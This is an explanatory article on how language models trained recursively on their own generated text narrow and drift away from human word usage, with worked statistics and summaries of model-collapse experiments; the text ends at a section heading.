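# Loss of human grounding when language models train on their own generated data

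## What is human grounding, and how do models come to train on their own text?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of human writing, including web pages, books, encyclopedias, forum posts and program code. Many then train it further on self-generated data, meaning text produced by the model itself or an earlier model in the same line. A model's imitation of human language is never exact, so training on this data can shift its use of words away from how people use them. This shift is called loss of human grounding. Its size depends heavily on how the training is done. Whether an affected model also misunderstands what people ask of it is a separate question.

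### A distribution fitted to human text

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of a model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to other words. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

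The probabilities come from human writing, and the simplest language models calculate them by counting. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, use 9,332 questions that people put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. The word "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the fitted model gives "to" a probability of about 0.66 after "want". A neural network instead turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and predicts the next token from the vectors before it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network so that this token becomes more probable in that context and the others less. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together.

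Both methods aim at the human distribution, the probabilities with which people produce each piece of text in a given context. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) treat this distribution as a fixed but unknown point and accept that it cannot be computed. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, which trains models on tasks with checkable answers.) Context matters because people do not all write alike. When Jurafsky and Martin fitted simple models to Shakespeare and to the Wall Street Journal, the sentences the two models generated had nothing in common. They also note that tweets in African American English or Nigerian Pidgin follow different patterns. A model that departs from newspaper English may therefore still be well within human usage.

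Any finite collection of text also leaves out things that people could say. A corpus might contain "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers", and a model that relies only on counts would give the phrase a probability of zero.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

Researchers mostly use two numbers to express how well a model fits a text or a distribution.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a particular text, on average per token. The calculation multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N tokens, inverts the product and takes the Nth root. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a toy language with three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, the same as picking at random among three options at each step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two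 colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. Lower is better, so the second model scores better overall, even though it gave "blue" a probability of only 0.1 and the first model gave it one third. Because perplexity is an average, it can improve while a model's predictions of rare words get worse.

KL divergence compares two whole distributions. For a human distribution P and a model's distribution Q, it is the sum, over all possible texts x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose that in some context people write "sofa" 90% of the time and "settee" 10%, while a model writes them 99% and 1% of the time. Then

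0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144.

The result would be zero if the two distributions were identical. Here the only positive term comes from the rare word. If the model's share for "settee" fell to 0.1%, the divergence would rise to about 0.37, and if the share fell to zero, the divergence would be infinite. The order of the two distributions also matters. Using the model's distribution as P in the same 99-to-1 example gives only 0.071.

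Sullivan and Koller define a model's language drift as the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's, in that order, averaged over the prompts that people give. This measure rises sharply when a model loses the tail, which is the rare words, senses, facts and styles that each make up a small share of human text. Other researchers compare different distributions, so a KL divergence figure is hard to interpret without knowing which two it compares and in which order.

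### Human grounding and concepts

Human grounding is how closely a model's use of words, and the concepts behind that use, match those of the people whose text it learned from. It differs from symbol grounding, which concerns how words could mean anything to a system that only passes from one symbol to other symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared such a system to someone learning Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, and looked for the answer in perception. A model could match human usage closely without having seen or handled anything, while a robot with cameras and arms could reliably connect its words to objects and still sort those objects in ways no person would.

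The two ideas are connected because a model that learns from text alone has no link to the world except what people wrote about it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models do not solve Harnad's problem, and that any grounding available to them is "human-delivered". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that the ways people refer to things have left traces in language, and that training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. The two works disagree about what a model achieves, but both say that any grounding comes from human language. Text written by models carries the same traces second-hand, with whatever the models lost or altered.

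The meaning of "concept" varies in this literature. For practical purposes, a model's concept is whatever the model treats as falling under a word, and researchers can look for it in three places.

Researchers can examine a model's grasp of a word through its pattern of use, meaning the sentences in which the word occurs and the inferences the model draws with it. Someone who has learned that bachelors are unmarried males can conclude from "he is a bachelor" that he has no wife. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that meaning arises largely from such roles, and that language models likely capture important parts of it. Researchers can also examine application, or what the model applies the word to. Harnad's example is the ability to call a horse a horse, and not a mule or a donkey. To test this in a text-only model, the experimenter has to describe the animal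 and see which name the model gives. Researchers can also study the internal representation, which consists of the vectors and other numerical states that the network computes when it processes the word.

Evidence about one of these is not automatically evidence about the others. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a superintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, and begins to answer in their place. Even faultless messages about coconuts would not establish that the octopus could pick out a coconut. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) raises the same worry with a more everyday example, in which a model can output "Apples are fruits" although, having learned from language alone, it cannot sort apples from oranges. Evidence from inside a model is also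 limited. Harnad points out that telling things apart is independent of identifying them, so a network whose vectors separate descriptions of horses from descriptions of mules may still attach the wrong name to both. A change in the vectors also does not prove a change in use, because two networks can produce the same output through different numbers.

### Four routes by which a model's text becomes training data

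In the simplest case, models come to train on generated text without anyone planning it, because people post chatbot output online and companies scrape the web for the next round of training. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that no method of identifying such text has been entirely successful, so developers cannot simply remove it. The training data remains tied to people in two ways. Human writers continue to publish, so generated pages join human ones in the corpus rather than replacing them all at once. People also choose which chatbot output to post, and Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, told the magazine that they weed out material that is false or makes no sense. This filter probably catches nonsense far better than blandness, since hardly anyone discards a passable paragraph because it lacks rare words.

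Language models now help select training text even when people wrote all of it. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus whose makers had a language model rate documents for educational value and used the ratings to train an automatic filter. The model's ratings therefore partly determine the proportions of different kinds of human writing in such a corpus.

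Developers also deliberately generate text for pretraining, the long initial phase of next-token prediction. Pretraining may require more text than people can supply. The research institute Epoch AI has predicted, according to Communications of the ACM, that new text for training will run out sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can fill the gap by prompting a model to write new documents or transform existing ones, or by letting several models interact. How much human grounding remains depends on the method. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia article starts from facts and distinctions that a person wrote down, even if it changes the phrasing. If it writes from a prompt alone, the only human contribution is the prompt and whatever the model retained from its earlier training.

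Models can also generate the data used to train them to follow instructions. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the example responses token by token. People can write the pairs, but that is expensive. A model can instead generate both the instructions and the responses, and a filter then keeps the better ones. Human grounding then comes only from any examples people wrote to start the process and from the standard the filter applies, so it can become very weak. Yang and colleagues reserve the term self-improvement for loops that run without ongoing human annotation or correction, and in such a loop another model may judge the outputs. People can still take part in the selection,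 and Yunzhen Feng, a doctoral student at New York University who works on selecting generated data, told Communications of the ACM that including human assessments improves the result.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) describes this process for tasks with checkable answers. Given a question, the current model generates an attempt consisting of its reasoning and a final answer. A verifier marks the attempt 1 if correct and 0 if not, and training then makes success more probable. Because the current model generates the samples at every step, the training text changes as the model does. People still provide the problems, or at least the rules for checking a solution, and the model begins with the language it learned from them. But in the version that Sullivan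 and Koller analyse, the reward depends only on the final answer. The reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its answer, has no human text as its target, so it can drift in pursuit of reward.

*Balancing Reference Guidance* treats the model's own correct attempts as the ideal distribution and uses KL divergence to measure how far other sets of correct solutions are from it. This may be sensible for efficient learning, but a model could score perfectly on this measure and still be far from human language.

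Training on generated text by any of these routes can happen once or repeatedly. In recursive training, each new model trains on text that the previous one produced. Each round is called a generation, and generation 0 trains only on human text. According to Gal, a single use of generated data, such as supplementing scarce medical images, carries no danger of model collapse, a runaway degradation that requires a series of steps, each dependent on the output of the last.

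### Narrowing, shift and private code

Researchers use "language drift" for nearly any movement away from human language, in form, meaning or use. The term covers three outcomes that require different evidence, and the two words from the KL example can help distinguish them.

In narrowing, rare usage disappears. For example, the model stops writing "settee", although people still write it. According to Gal, a finite sample of generated text may contain no instance of a rare item, so a successor trained only on that sample cannot learn it. The words that survive can keep their ordinary meanings. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that the same process could erase demographic groups that make up a small part of the data, but that this possibility has not been well studied.

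Shift, also called semantic drift, is a change in what a word refers to. The model still writes "settee" as often as people do, but uses it for footstools. A count of word frequencies would miss this. A KL divergence over whole texts would register it in principle, because the surrounding sentences would differ, but would not identify the cause. Sullivan and Koller give an example from a small model trained with reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems. In its reasoning, the model conflates the cost of a dog, which the problem never states, with the cost of grooming the dog. We can't tell from a single trace whether the words had acquired a new reference or the model had merely slipped, so a convincing case for shift needs the same odd usage across many contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that people, too, may mean different things by the same words and have to work out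 a common reference in conversation.

Private code is text that is useful to the model but that a human reader cannot follow. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which advanced reasoning models sometimes wrote seemingly nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages considerably harmed performance, which suggests that they were more than noise. Legibility depends on the reader, and researchers often use a second model in place of a human. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a frozen model, called the junior, and separately measures whether the trained model's overall token frequencies stay near the junior's and whether the junior can predict each token from the ones before it. A trace could score well on both measures and still be unreadable to a human.

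All three outcomes show up in what a model writes. Understanding a request depends instead on how the model handles text that someone else wrote, so a model may fill its scratch work with indecipherable fragments and still follow a plainly worded instruction exactly.

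## How does learning from copies move a model away from human usage?

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes model collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. Statistical approximation error arises because every training corpus is finite and leaves out some of what the previous model could have written. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution it is meant to learn. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network. The list omits the settings used to sample text, which often favour probable tokens. It also does not specify the direction in which usage will move, which research on how people pass languages on to one another helps to answer.

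### Sampling error

Suppose people use a word in a particular sense 1% of the time, and a model has learned this share exactly. If the model generates the next corpus and the word occurs in it 100 times, each occurrence has a 99% chance of carrying another sense, so the rare sense is absent with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the word occurs 10,000 times, that probability is practically zero. Only occurrences of this word matter, so even a corpus of billions of tokens gives little protection to a rare sense of a rarely used word.

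A model that copies the proportions in its training corpus also copies their random error, and the next corpus adds more. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that, for a model that only counts words, this process is identical to the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift in biology. In that model, each generation of a finite population draws its genes at random from the previous one, so the shares of gene variants change by chance and rare variants die out even when nothing selects against them. The senses of a word correspond to the gene variants, and the word's N occurrences in the corpus correspond to the population.

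Diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly picked occurrences of a word carry different senses, falls at a fixed average rate. In a new corpus of N occurrences, both picks land on the same occurrence with probability 1/N, and then the sense is the same. Otherwise, the picks are independent draws from the previous model and differ as often as before. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by (1 − 1/N) each generation. It halves in about 69 generations if N is 100, and in about 6,900 if N is 10,000.

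*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for next-token probabilities and also shows that, in any context, a single token eventually takes all the probability. Each token's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. The same holds for senses. The 1% sense disappears in 99 chains out of 100 and replaces every other sense in the remaining one. Its average share across all the chains therefore stays at 1%, so sampling error does not systematically raise or lower it.

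Human languages lose words in a similar way. *Words as alleles* derives the Wright–Fisher model from assumptions about how people learn and finds that it can account for the relationship between how common words are and how often they die out. Drift is stronger for rarer words because, as Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) explain, sampling error is larger in smaller samples.

Researchers differ on how fast this would happen in a language model. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, 2024) calculate that the number of generations before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original corpus. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, a word that occurred ten times has about an 82% chance, and a word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive. They conclude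 that collapse could be very slow because real corpora are large. Seddik and colleagues expect it to be fairly quick within a single context, because a corpus covers so many contexts that it has few examples of each.

The two papers disagree mostly about which N is relevant. A neural network treats similar contexts alike, so it pools their examples. The effective N is probably between the count for one exact context and the count for the word as a whole.

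The same factor, 1 − 1/n, appears for quantities that vary along a scale, such as sentence length. Suppose each model fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to n values sampled from the previous model's curve, using maximum likelihood to choose the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The estimated variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. This is usually smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the estimate is, on average, the previous curve's variance multiplied by 1 − 1/n. With 100 values per generation, about 37% of the original variance remains on average after 100 generations.

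Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the variance estimate and stops the average variance from shrinking, but the variance still collapses. Both Shumailov and colleagues and Suresh and colleagues analyse the corrected version and find that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because random changes in variance multiply over the generations. If the variance is equally likely to fall by half or rise by half, its average does not change, but one fall and one rise leave only 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the original. A few chains with very large variance keep the average up while the variance of the typical chain shrinks.

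The mean also moves as the spread shrinks. When Suresh and colleagues ran 25 chains from the same starting distribution, the spread tended to zero in all of them, but the means settled at different values. With the uncorrected estimate of variance, the random steps of the mean have a total variance equal to that of the starting distribution. A collapsed chain therefore ends up about as far from the original mean as a single random draw from that distribution.

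These calculations describe models that reproduce observed proportions exactly, so a sense that falls to zero can never return. In a neural network, a lost sense can return, because the network gives every token some probability and generalises from similar words and contexts. If a sense missing from the training data keeps a 0.1% probability each time the word is used, and the word occurs 100 times in the next corpus, the sense has about a 10% chance of reappearing there.

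When a model learns from copies, longer phrases are lost more easily than single words. Riis studies models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words and fall back on a shorter context when they have no example of the full one. The long context that made a distinctive phrase possible often disappears first, while the individual words survive. The text remains fluent but becomes more generic. A neural network that has seen few examples of an unusual phrase may well fall back on common ones in a similar way, although Riis does not claim that modern language models literally work like the models studied.

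All of these results assume that the sampled texts are independent of each other, and software can violate this. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines vLLM, a program for running language models. If a user gives vLLM one random seed for a whole batch, it uses the same random numbers for every text at a given step, so it tends to pick the same tokens in unrelated texts. Training makes those tokens more probable, and if the user keeps the seed for the next generation, the same random numbers tend to select them again. In one small model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations with the repeated seed, but stayed at about 0.999 when every text had its own seed. A rapid collapse in an experiment may therefore be a poor measure of how fast ordinary sampling error accumulates.

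### Biased sampling

Software often doesn't sample faithfully from the model's distribution, and when it doesn't, even an infinitely large corpus of generated text will differ from that distribution. Most programs divide the model's score for each token by a temperature setting, T, before turning the scores into probabilities. This divides the log-odds between any two tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by T. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more probable.

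Suppose the sentence "He went to the bank to" continues with either "withdraw" or "fish", so that the next word decides the sense of "bank". If people choose the financial sense 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1 and its log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 raises the log-odds to 2.20/0.9 = 2.44, which corresponds to a split of 92 to 8. If the next model learns this split perfectly and its text is also sampled at 0.9, the log-odds grow by the same factor again.

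| Generation | Log-odds | Odds | Share of the rarer sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.44 | 11.5 to 1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 15 to 1 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 3.01 | 20 to 1 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 3.72 | 41 to 1 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 6.30 | 545 to 1 | 0.2% |

After ten generations the split is about 99.8 to 0.2, even without sampling error. Ten rounds at temperature 0.9 have the same effect as sampling once at 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which most people would recognise as very conservative. The KL divergence between the human split and the model's is then about 0.31.

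Unlike in genetic drift, the more common option always wins. Near ties take longer to resolve. A split of 55 to 45 only reaches about 64 to 36 after ten generations, although it passes 99 to 1 after thirty. A temperature above 1 flattens the split instead, which also moves the model away from human usage. At 1.1, the 90/10 split would become about 70/30 in ten generations, and the model would write about fishing from banks three times as often as people do.

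The arithmetic is exact only when a single token determines a word's sense. A writer usually establishes the sense over several words, and temperature acts on each of those choices separately, so the combined effect on the sense could be larger or smaller than in the table.

Other sampling settings can remove rare usage at once. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, often 95%, and discards the rest. With a 95% threshold, it would keep both options in a 90/10 split but only the more common one in a 96/4 split. Combined with a temperature of 0.9, it would eliminate the rarer sense of "bank" by generation 3, when the common sense passes 95%. Greedy sampling, which always takes the most probable token, would eliminate it in the first round.

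Shumailov and colleagues generated the text for their language model experiments with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step and outputs the most probable result at the end. The loss they observed therefore resulted from both finite sampling and a strong preference for probable text, and their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Approximation error

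A model can also misrepresent a corpus that is complete and fairly sampled. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data that came from two. Suppose the two original curves are centred at −3 and +3, equally common, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting single curve is centred at 0 and has a variance of 10. The model therefore produces values near 0 most often, with about 25% falling between −1 and +1, where only about 2% of the original data lay.

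The equivalent in language would be a model that merges two senses of a word into an intermediate use that no speaker has. The example shows that an imperfect fit can add new usage as well as remove old usage, but it does not show that language models merge senses in this way.

If nothing else goes wrong, this kind of error occurs only once. The second model has to fit data from a single bell curve, which it can do perfectly. Riis proves something similar for models that predict from a fixed number of preceding words. Given unlimited text, such a model reproduces a whole family of distributions without change. In the first generation, a model that sees only the last two words can lose the agreement between a subject and a verb six words later, and all later generations will then preserve the loss. A chain of models that has stopped changing may therefore be quite far from human usage.

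Errors in the training procedure recur because every new model is trained again. Suppose the optimiser consistently gives a rare sense of a word only 95% of the share it has in the training corpus. After ten generations, a sense that started at 10% is down to 0.95^10 × 10%, or about 6%. The error can also go the other way. Shumailov and colleagues describe a model that overfits its training data, assigns high probability to regions where there was little or no data, and then generates samples from them, which the next model cannot identify as mistakes.

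Shumailov and colleagues note that a network's greater expressive power can counteract statistical noise or compound it. A more expressive network can represent the human distribution better, but it can also reproduce the accidental gaps of a finite corpus more precisely. A less expressive network would smooth over some of those gaps, but it would also blur some real distinctions.

### The learner's own bias

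What a learner concludes from a text depends partly on the learner. The linguist Simon Kirby studied the consequences in his iterated learning model, which *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses mathematically. Kirby's model is recursive training with people in place of language models. The first learner hears some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them, and produces new utterances for the second learner, who does the same for the third.

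Griffiths and Kalish assume that the learners are Bayesian. Each one has a prior P(h), the probability it gives to a language h before hearing anything. A speaker of h produces the utterances d with probability P(d|h). On hearing them, the learner calculates the posterior

P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d),

where P(d) is the probability of the utterances averaged over all languages according to the prior. The learner then picks a language at random according to these posterior probabilities.

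If the probability that a learner speaks each language equals the prior at some point in the chain, that learner produces each utterance d with probability P(d). The chance that the next learner adopts language h is the sum, over all possible utterances, of P(h|d) × P(d). By the formula for the posterior, this equals the sum of P(d|h) × P(h). The probabilities P(d|h) add up to 1 because a speaker of h must say something, so the sum is P(h), and the chain stays at the prior from then on.

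The chain also reaches the prior from any starting point, provided that learners can get from any language to any other through overlap between the languages or errors in speech. This happens because every learner applies the prior again, while the first speaker's utterances enter the chain only once. Without overlap or errors, the chain never leaves the first speaker's language.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that each contain a single word, "Gavagai!". The languages differ in which objects the word applies to, but agree on half of the objects. Speakers make errors 5% of the time, and each learner observes one object and whether the speaker says the word. Learners start with a prior of 60% for language A and 40% for language B. If the first speaker uses B, the equations give the next learner a 36% chance of choosing A, the one after that 50%, and the fifth 59.4%.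 If the first speaker uses A, the chances are 76%, 66% and 60.4%. By the fifth learner, the chance of choosing A is close to the prior's 60% whichever language the first speaker used.

Giving each learner more data slows the process but doesn't change the long-run result. In Griffiths and Kalish's simulation with 260 possible languages, the same language tended to persist for longer when each learner heard more utterances, but over many generations the languages still occurred about as often as the prior predicted. Experiments with people also support the theory. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), participants passed on relationships between quantities instead of languages, and the chains converged on the learners' biases.

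The outcome changes if each learner picks the most probable language instead of sampling from the posterior. When A and B agree on the observed object, the observation provides no evidence for either over the other, so the learner always chooses A because the prior favours it. With the same settings as before, a learner who hears a speaker of B adopts A with probability 52.5%, while a learner who hears a speaker of A adopts B with probability only 2.5%. In the long run, the chain is in language A about 95% of the time, although the prior gave A only 60%. This figure would be the same if the prior were 51% or 90%, because the result now depends only on the overlap between the languages, the error rate and which language the prior favours. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, likewise find that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases.

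It isn't clear which of these learners a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish mention that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis, which would suggest that recursive training amplifies weak preferences. But a network learns a whole distribution, so it can represent a 60/40 mixture of usages and pass it on without choosing between them. The proofs also assume that all learners share a prior and know how speakers produce their utterances. Neither assumption fits very well when successive models differ in architecture and sampling settings.

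The word "prior" can also be misleading, because Griffiths and Kalish use it for everything that makes one language easier to learn than another, including what the learner knows from other data. For a network trained from scratch, this would be mainly its architecture and optimiser. But if developers start each generation from a fresh copy of a model pretrained on human text, the prior also includes what the model learned from that text. Convergence to such a prior might leave usage fairly close to human, depending on how much of the pretraining survives each round.

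Smoothing, which protects rare senses from extinction, also introduces bias. A learner might add one imaginary occurrence of each of a word's two senses before calculating their shares, so that neither can reach zero. If the word really occurs 100 times per generation, the extra occurrences pull each sense's expected share towards 50%, halving the gap about every 35 generations. After the first 35, a sense that people use 1% of the time would have an average share of about 25%. A learner that only counts keeps the expected share at 1%, but it loses the sense altogether in most chains.

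### Which mechanisms narrow usage and which shift it

Sampling error and low-temperature sampling mainly produce narrowing. In the two-sense example, low temperature cannot produce a shift, because the more common sense stays more common at every step. Sampling error occasionally can, as in the one chain out of 100 where the 1% sense replaces the common one and the word comes to mean something else. *Structural Drift*, which models learners in a chain like the game of Telephone, also describes how fluctuations in finite samples can change the semantics of a language. In that paper, however, a symbol's semantics comes from its place in the structure of the text, which is closer to a pattern of use than to reference.

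Approximation error and the learner's bias can both cause systematic shift. The merged bell curves put the most probability where people put very little. In the "Gavagai!" example, the two languages use the same word for different objects, so a chain that starts with speakers of B and ends mostly in A has changed what the word refers to. Both mechanisms can also cause narrowing if the network fits rare usage badly or is biased towards common forms.

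Running several chains from the same starting model with different random seeds could distinguish chance from bias. If sampling error is responsible, different senses should survive in different chains, and larger corpora should slow the change. A bias in the learner would move all the chains in the same direction, and a larger corpus might slow them without changing where they end up.

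## What do language models lose over several generations of training on their own text?

In most experiments, models lose rare words and rare sentence patterns early. They often lose variety in sentence structure next, and some end up repeating one phrase until they reach the length limit. The experiments are good evidence that the models' language narrows, but much weaker evidence about whether the surviving words still refer to the same things, because few of their measures concern reference.

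### The first language-model experiment

The best-known experiment, by Shumailov and colleagues, used OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, using the five-way beam search described earlier. The next model was trained on these continuations. The prompts came from the original articles in every round, so human text still influenced what the models wrote.

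Fine-tuning OPT-125M on real articles lowered its perplexity on the Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. In one version of the experiment, the later models trained for five epochs (passes through the data) without any original articles. Shumailov and colleagues describe the resulting loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Their plot reaches about 60, so this is probably an increase over the initial 34. If so, the typical probability that a model gave to the next token of a real article fell from 1 in 34 to between 1 in 54 and 1 in 62.

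In the other version, each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the plotted perplexities stay between about 32 and 42. But these models trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not fully explain the result.

Higher perplexity on human text shows only that a model predicts that text less well. To see what had changed, the researchers had the first model, which had learned from real articles, score the text its successors wrote. Over the generations, the first model assigned high probability to more and more of that text, which indicates that the output was narrowing. But some of the text was so improbable that the first model would practically never have written it. A model that only drops rare usage wouldn't produce such text, so the later models must also have picked up errors. The scores don't show whether any of these errors were changes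 in meaning.

The paper also shows how different generations continued one prompt about who designed the towers of medieval parish churches. Generation 0 wrote about revival architecture, although it dated one church first to the 18th century and then to the late 19th. Generation 1 mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 listed languages into which something had been translated, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

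The jackrabbit example, which people often remember about model collapse, is poor evidence of semantic drift. The text had gone off topic, but "jackrabbit" may well have kept its ordinary meaning. Both late outputs are lists, and a search for the most probable continuation tends to favour lists because each item makes another likely.

To test whether such repetition was causing the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues penalised models for repeating themselves. The penalty led the models to produce less probable continuations, and the successors trained on that text did worse, with double the perplexity of the original experiment.

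### Words and phrases

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured separately how much variety remained in wording, sentence structure and content. They trained six models in a row, each from a fresh copy of OPT-350M, with the first trained on human text and each later one only on the previous model's output. They did this for summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories.

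The researchers measured variety in wording as the share of three-word sequences in the output that were distinct. For structure, they used a parser to diagram each sentence's grammatical relations, then measured the average difference between the diagrams. For content, they used a separate network to turn each sentence into a vector, then took the average distance between vectors. All values in the table are percentages, and higher means more varied.

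| Measure | Task | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | News | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Abstracts | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Stories | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Structure | News | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Abstracts | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Stories | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Content | News | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| | Abstracts | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| | Stories | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

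Wording became less varied in every task. But for stories, more than four-fifths of the drop had already appeared in the output of the first model, which had not been trained on generated text, so recursive training can't explain that part. It must come from the first model's limitations and from the sampling settings, which favoured probable tokens in all three tasks. The settings for news (a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p threshold of 10%) were so conservative that the model nearly always wrote its most probable token.

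Guo and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that creative tasks suffer most. Between the first and the sixth model, structural variety fell by more than half for stories and by half for news. Distinct three-word sequences fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news and 39% for abstracts. The comparison between tasks is also hard to interpret because each task had its own sampling settings.

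A common feature of human writing can become exaggerated over several generations of training. Many human-written abstracts in computational linguistics include one link to the authors' code or data. When the fifth model completed an abstract about a translation system, it included five links and repeated statements that the code was available.

Variety of content barely changed. The researchers say that coherence between sentences declined instead, although they report no separate measure of it. Word meanings could have shifted even though variety of content was stable. If a model began to use "settee" for footstools, for example, its sentences could still differ from each other as much as before. The experiment therefore shows that form narrowed, but it doesn't test whether meanings shifted.

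In another run on stories, the researchers added fresh human stories to each round, about one for every four generated ones by their stated proportions. This only slightly reduced the decline.

### Rare constructions and irregular verbs

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a more recent preprint, gives a more detailed order of loss. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both with about seven billion parameters, over ten generations. They started with 50,000 passages of mostly human text from the Pile, a large public corpus. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations at a temperature of 0.8, and the next model learned from them. Every new model started from the original pretrained network, so changes could pass down the chain only through the text. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

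The number of different words in Llama's output fell from 28,412 to 14,209. Mistral started from the same corpus and ended at 15,347. Guo, Wu and Yiu also report a lower Zipf exponent, which they read as narrowing. The exponent describes how steeply frequency drops from common words to rare ones, so a lower value on its own means that word frequencies have become more even. The vocabulary count is therefore clearer evidence of narrowing.

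The researchers also tracked 50 grammatical constructions in English. After ten generations, the rarest quarter retained 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The parser that identified the constructions made more mistakes with rare ones, but the researchers calculated that correcting for this would raise the 32% only to about 39%.

The next table gives the average generation up to which a type of construction kept more than half of its diversity.

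| Type of construction | Example | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | "Who cares?" as a rhetorical question | 3.1 generations |
| Pragmatic | "It was Anna who called" | 4.2 generations |
| Morphological | "The letter was sent" | 6.1 generations |
| Syntactic | "Anna sent the letter" | 8.7 generations |

The paper offers two explanations for this order. One is that frequent constructions are well established and so resist loss. The other is that language models are better at grammatical form than at using language for a purpose, such as emphasising who called. The two are hard to separate because constructions with a special discourse purpose also tend to be rare. The correlation between a construction's survival and the logarithm of its frequency is 0.73, so frequency alone accounts for about half of the variation. The paper argues that ordinary model collapse would degrade all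 constructions uniformly, but sampling error already removes rare items first.

Models also lose irregular verb forms. In a test set of 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. According to the paper, "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by generation 3, and by generation 10 even "goed" appeared in otherwise normal sentences. Regular forms also became more common in German (48% to 70%) and Turkish (71% to 91%).

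Narrowing can't explain this, because people almost never write "goed", and sampling at a temperature of 0.8 should favour "went" even more strongly than the model does. If the result holds up, the learner's bias towards regular forms must have outweighed both the data and the sampling. This would be language drift in form but not in reference, since "wringed" still means what "wrung" did.

### Compositionality

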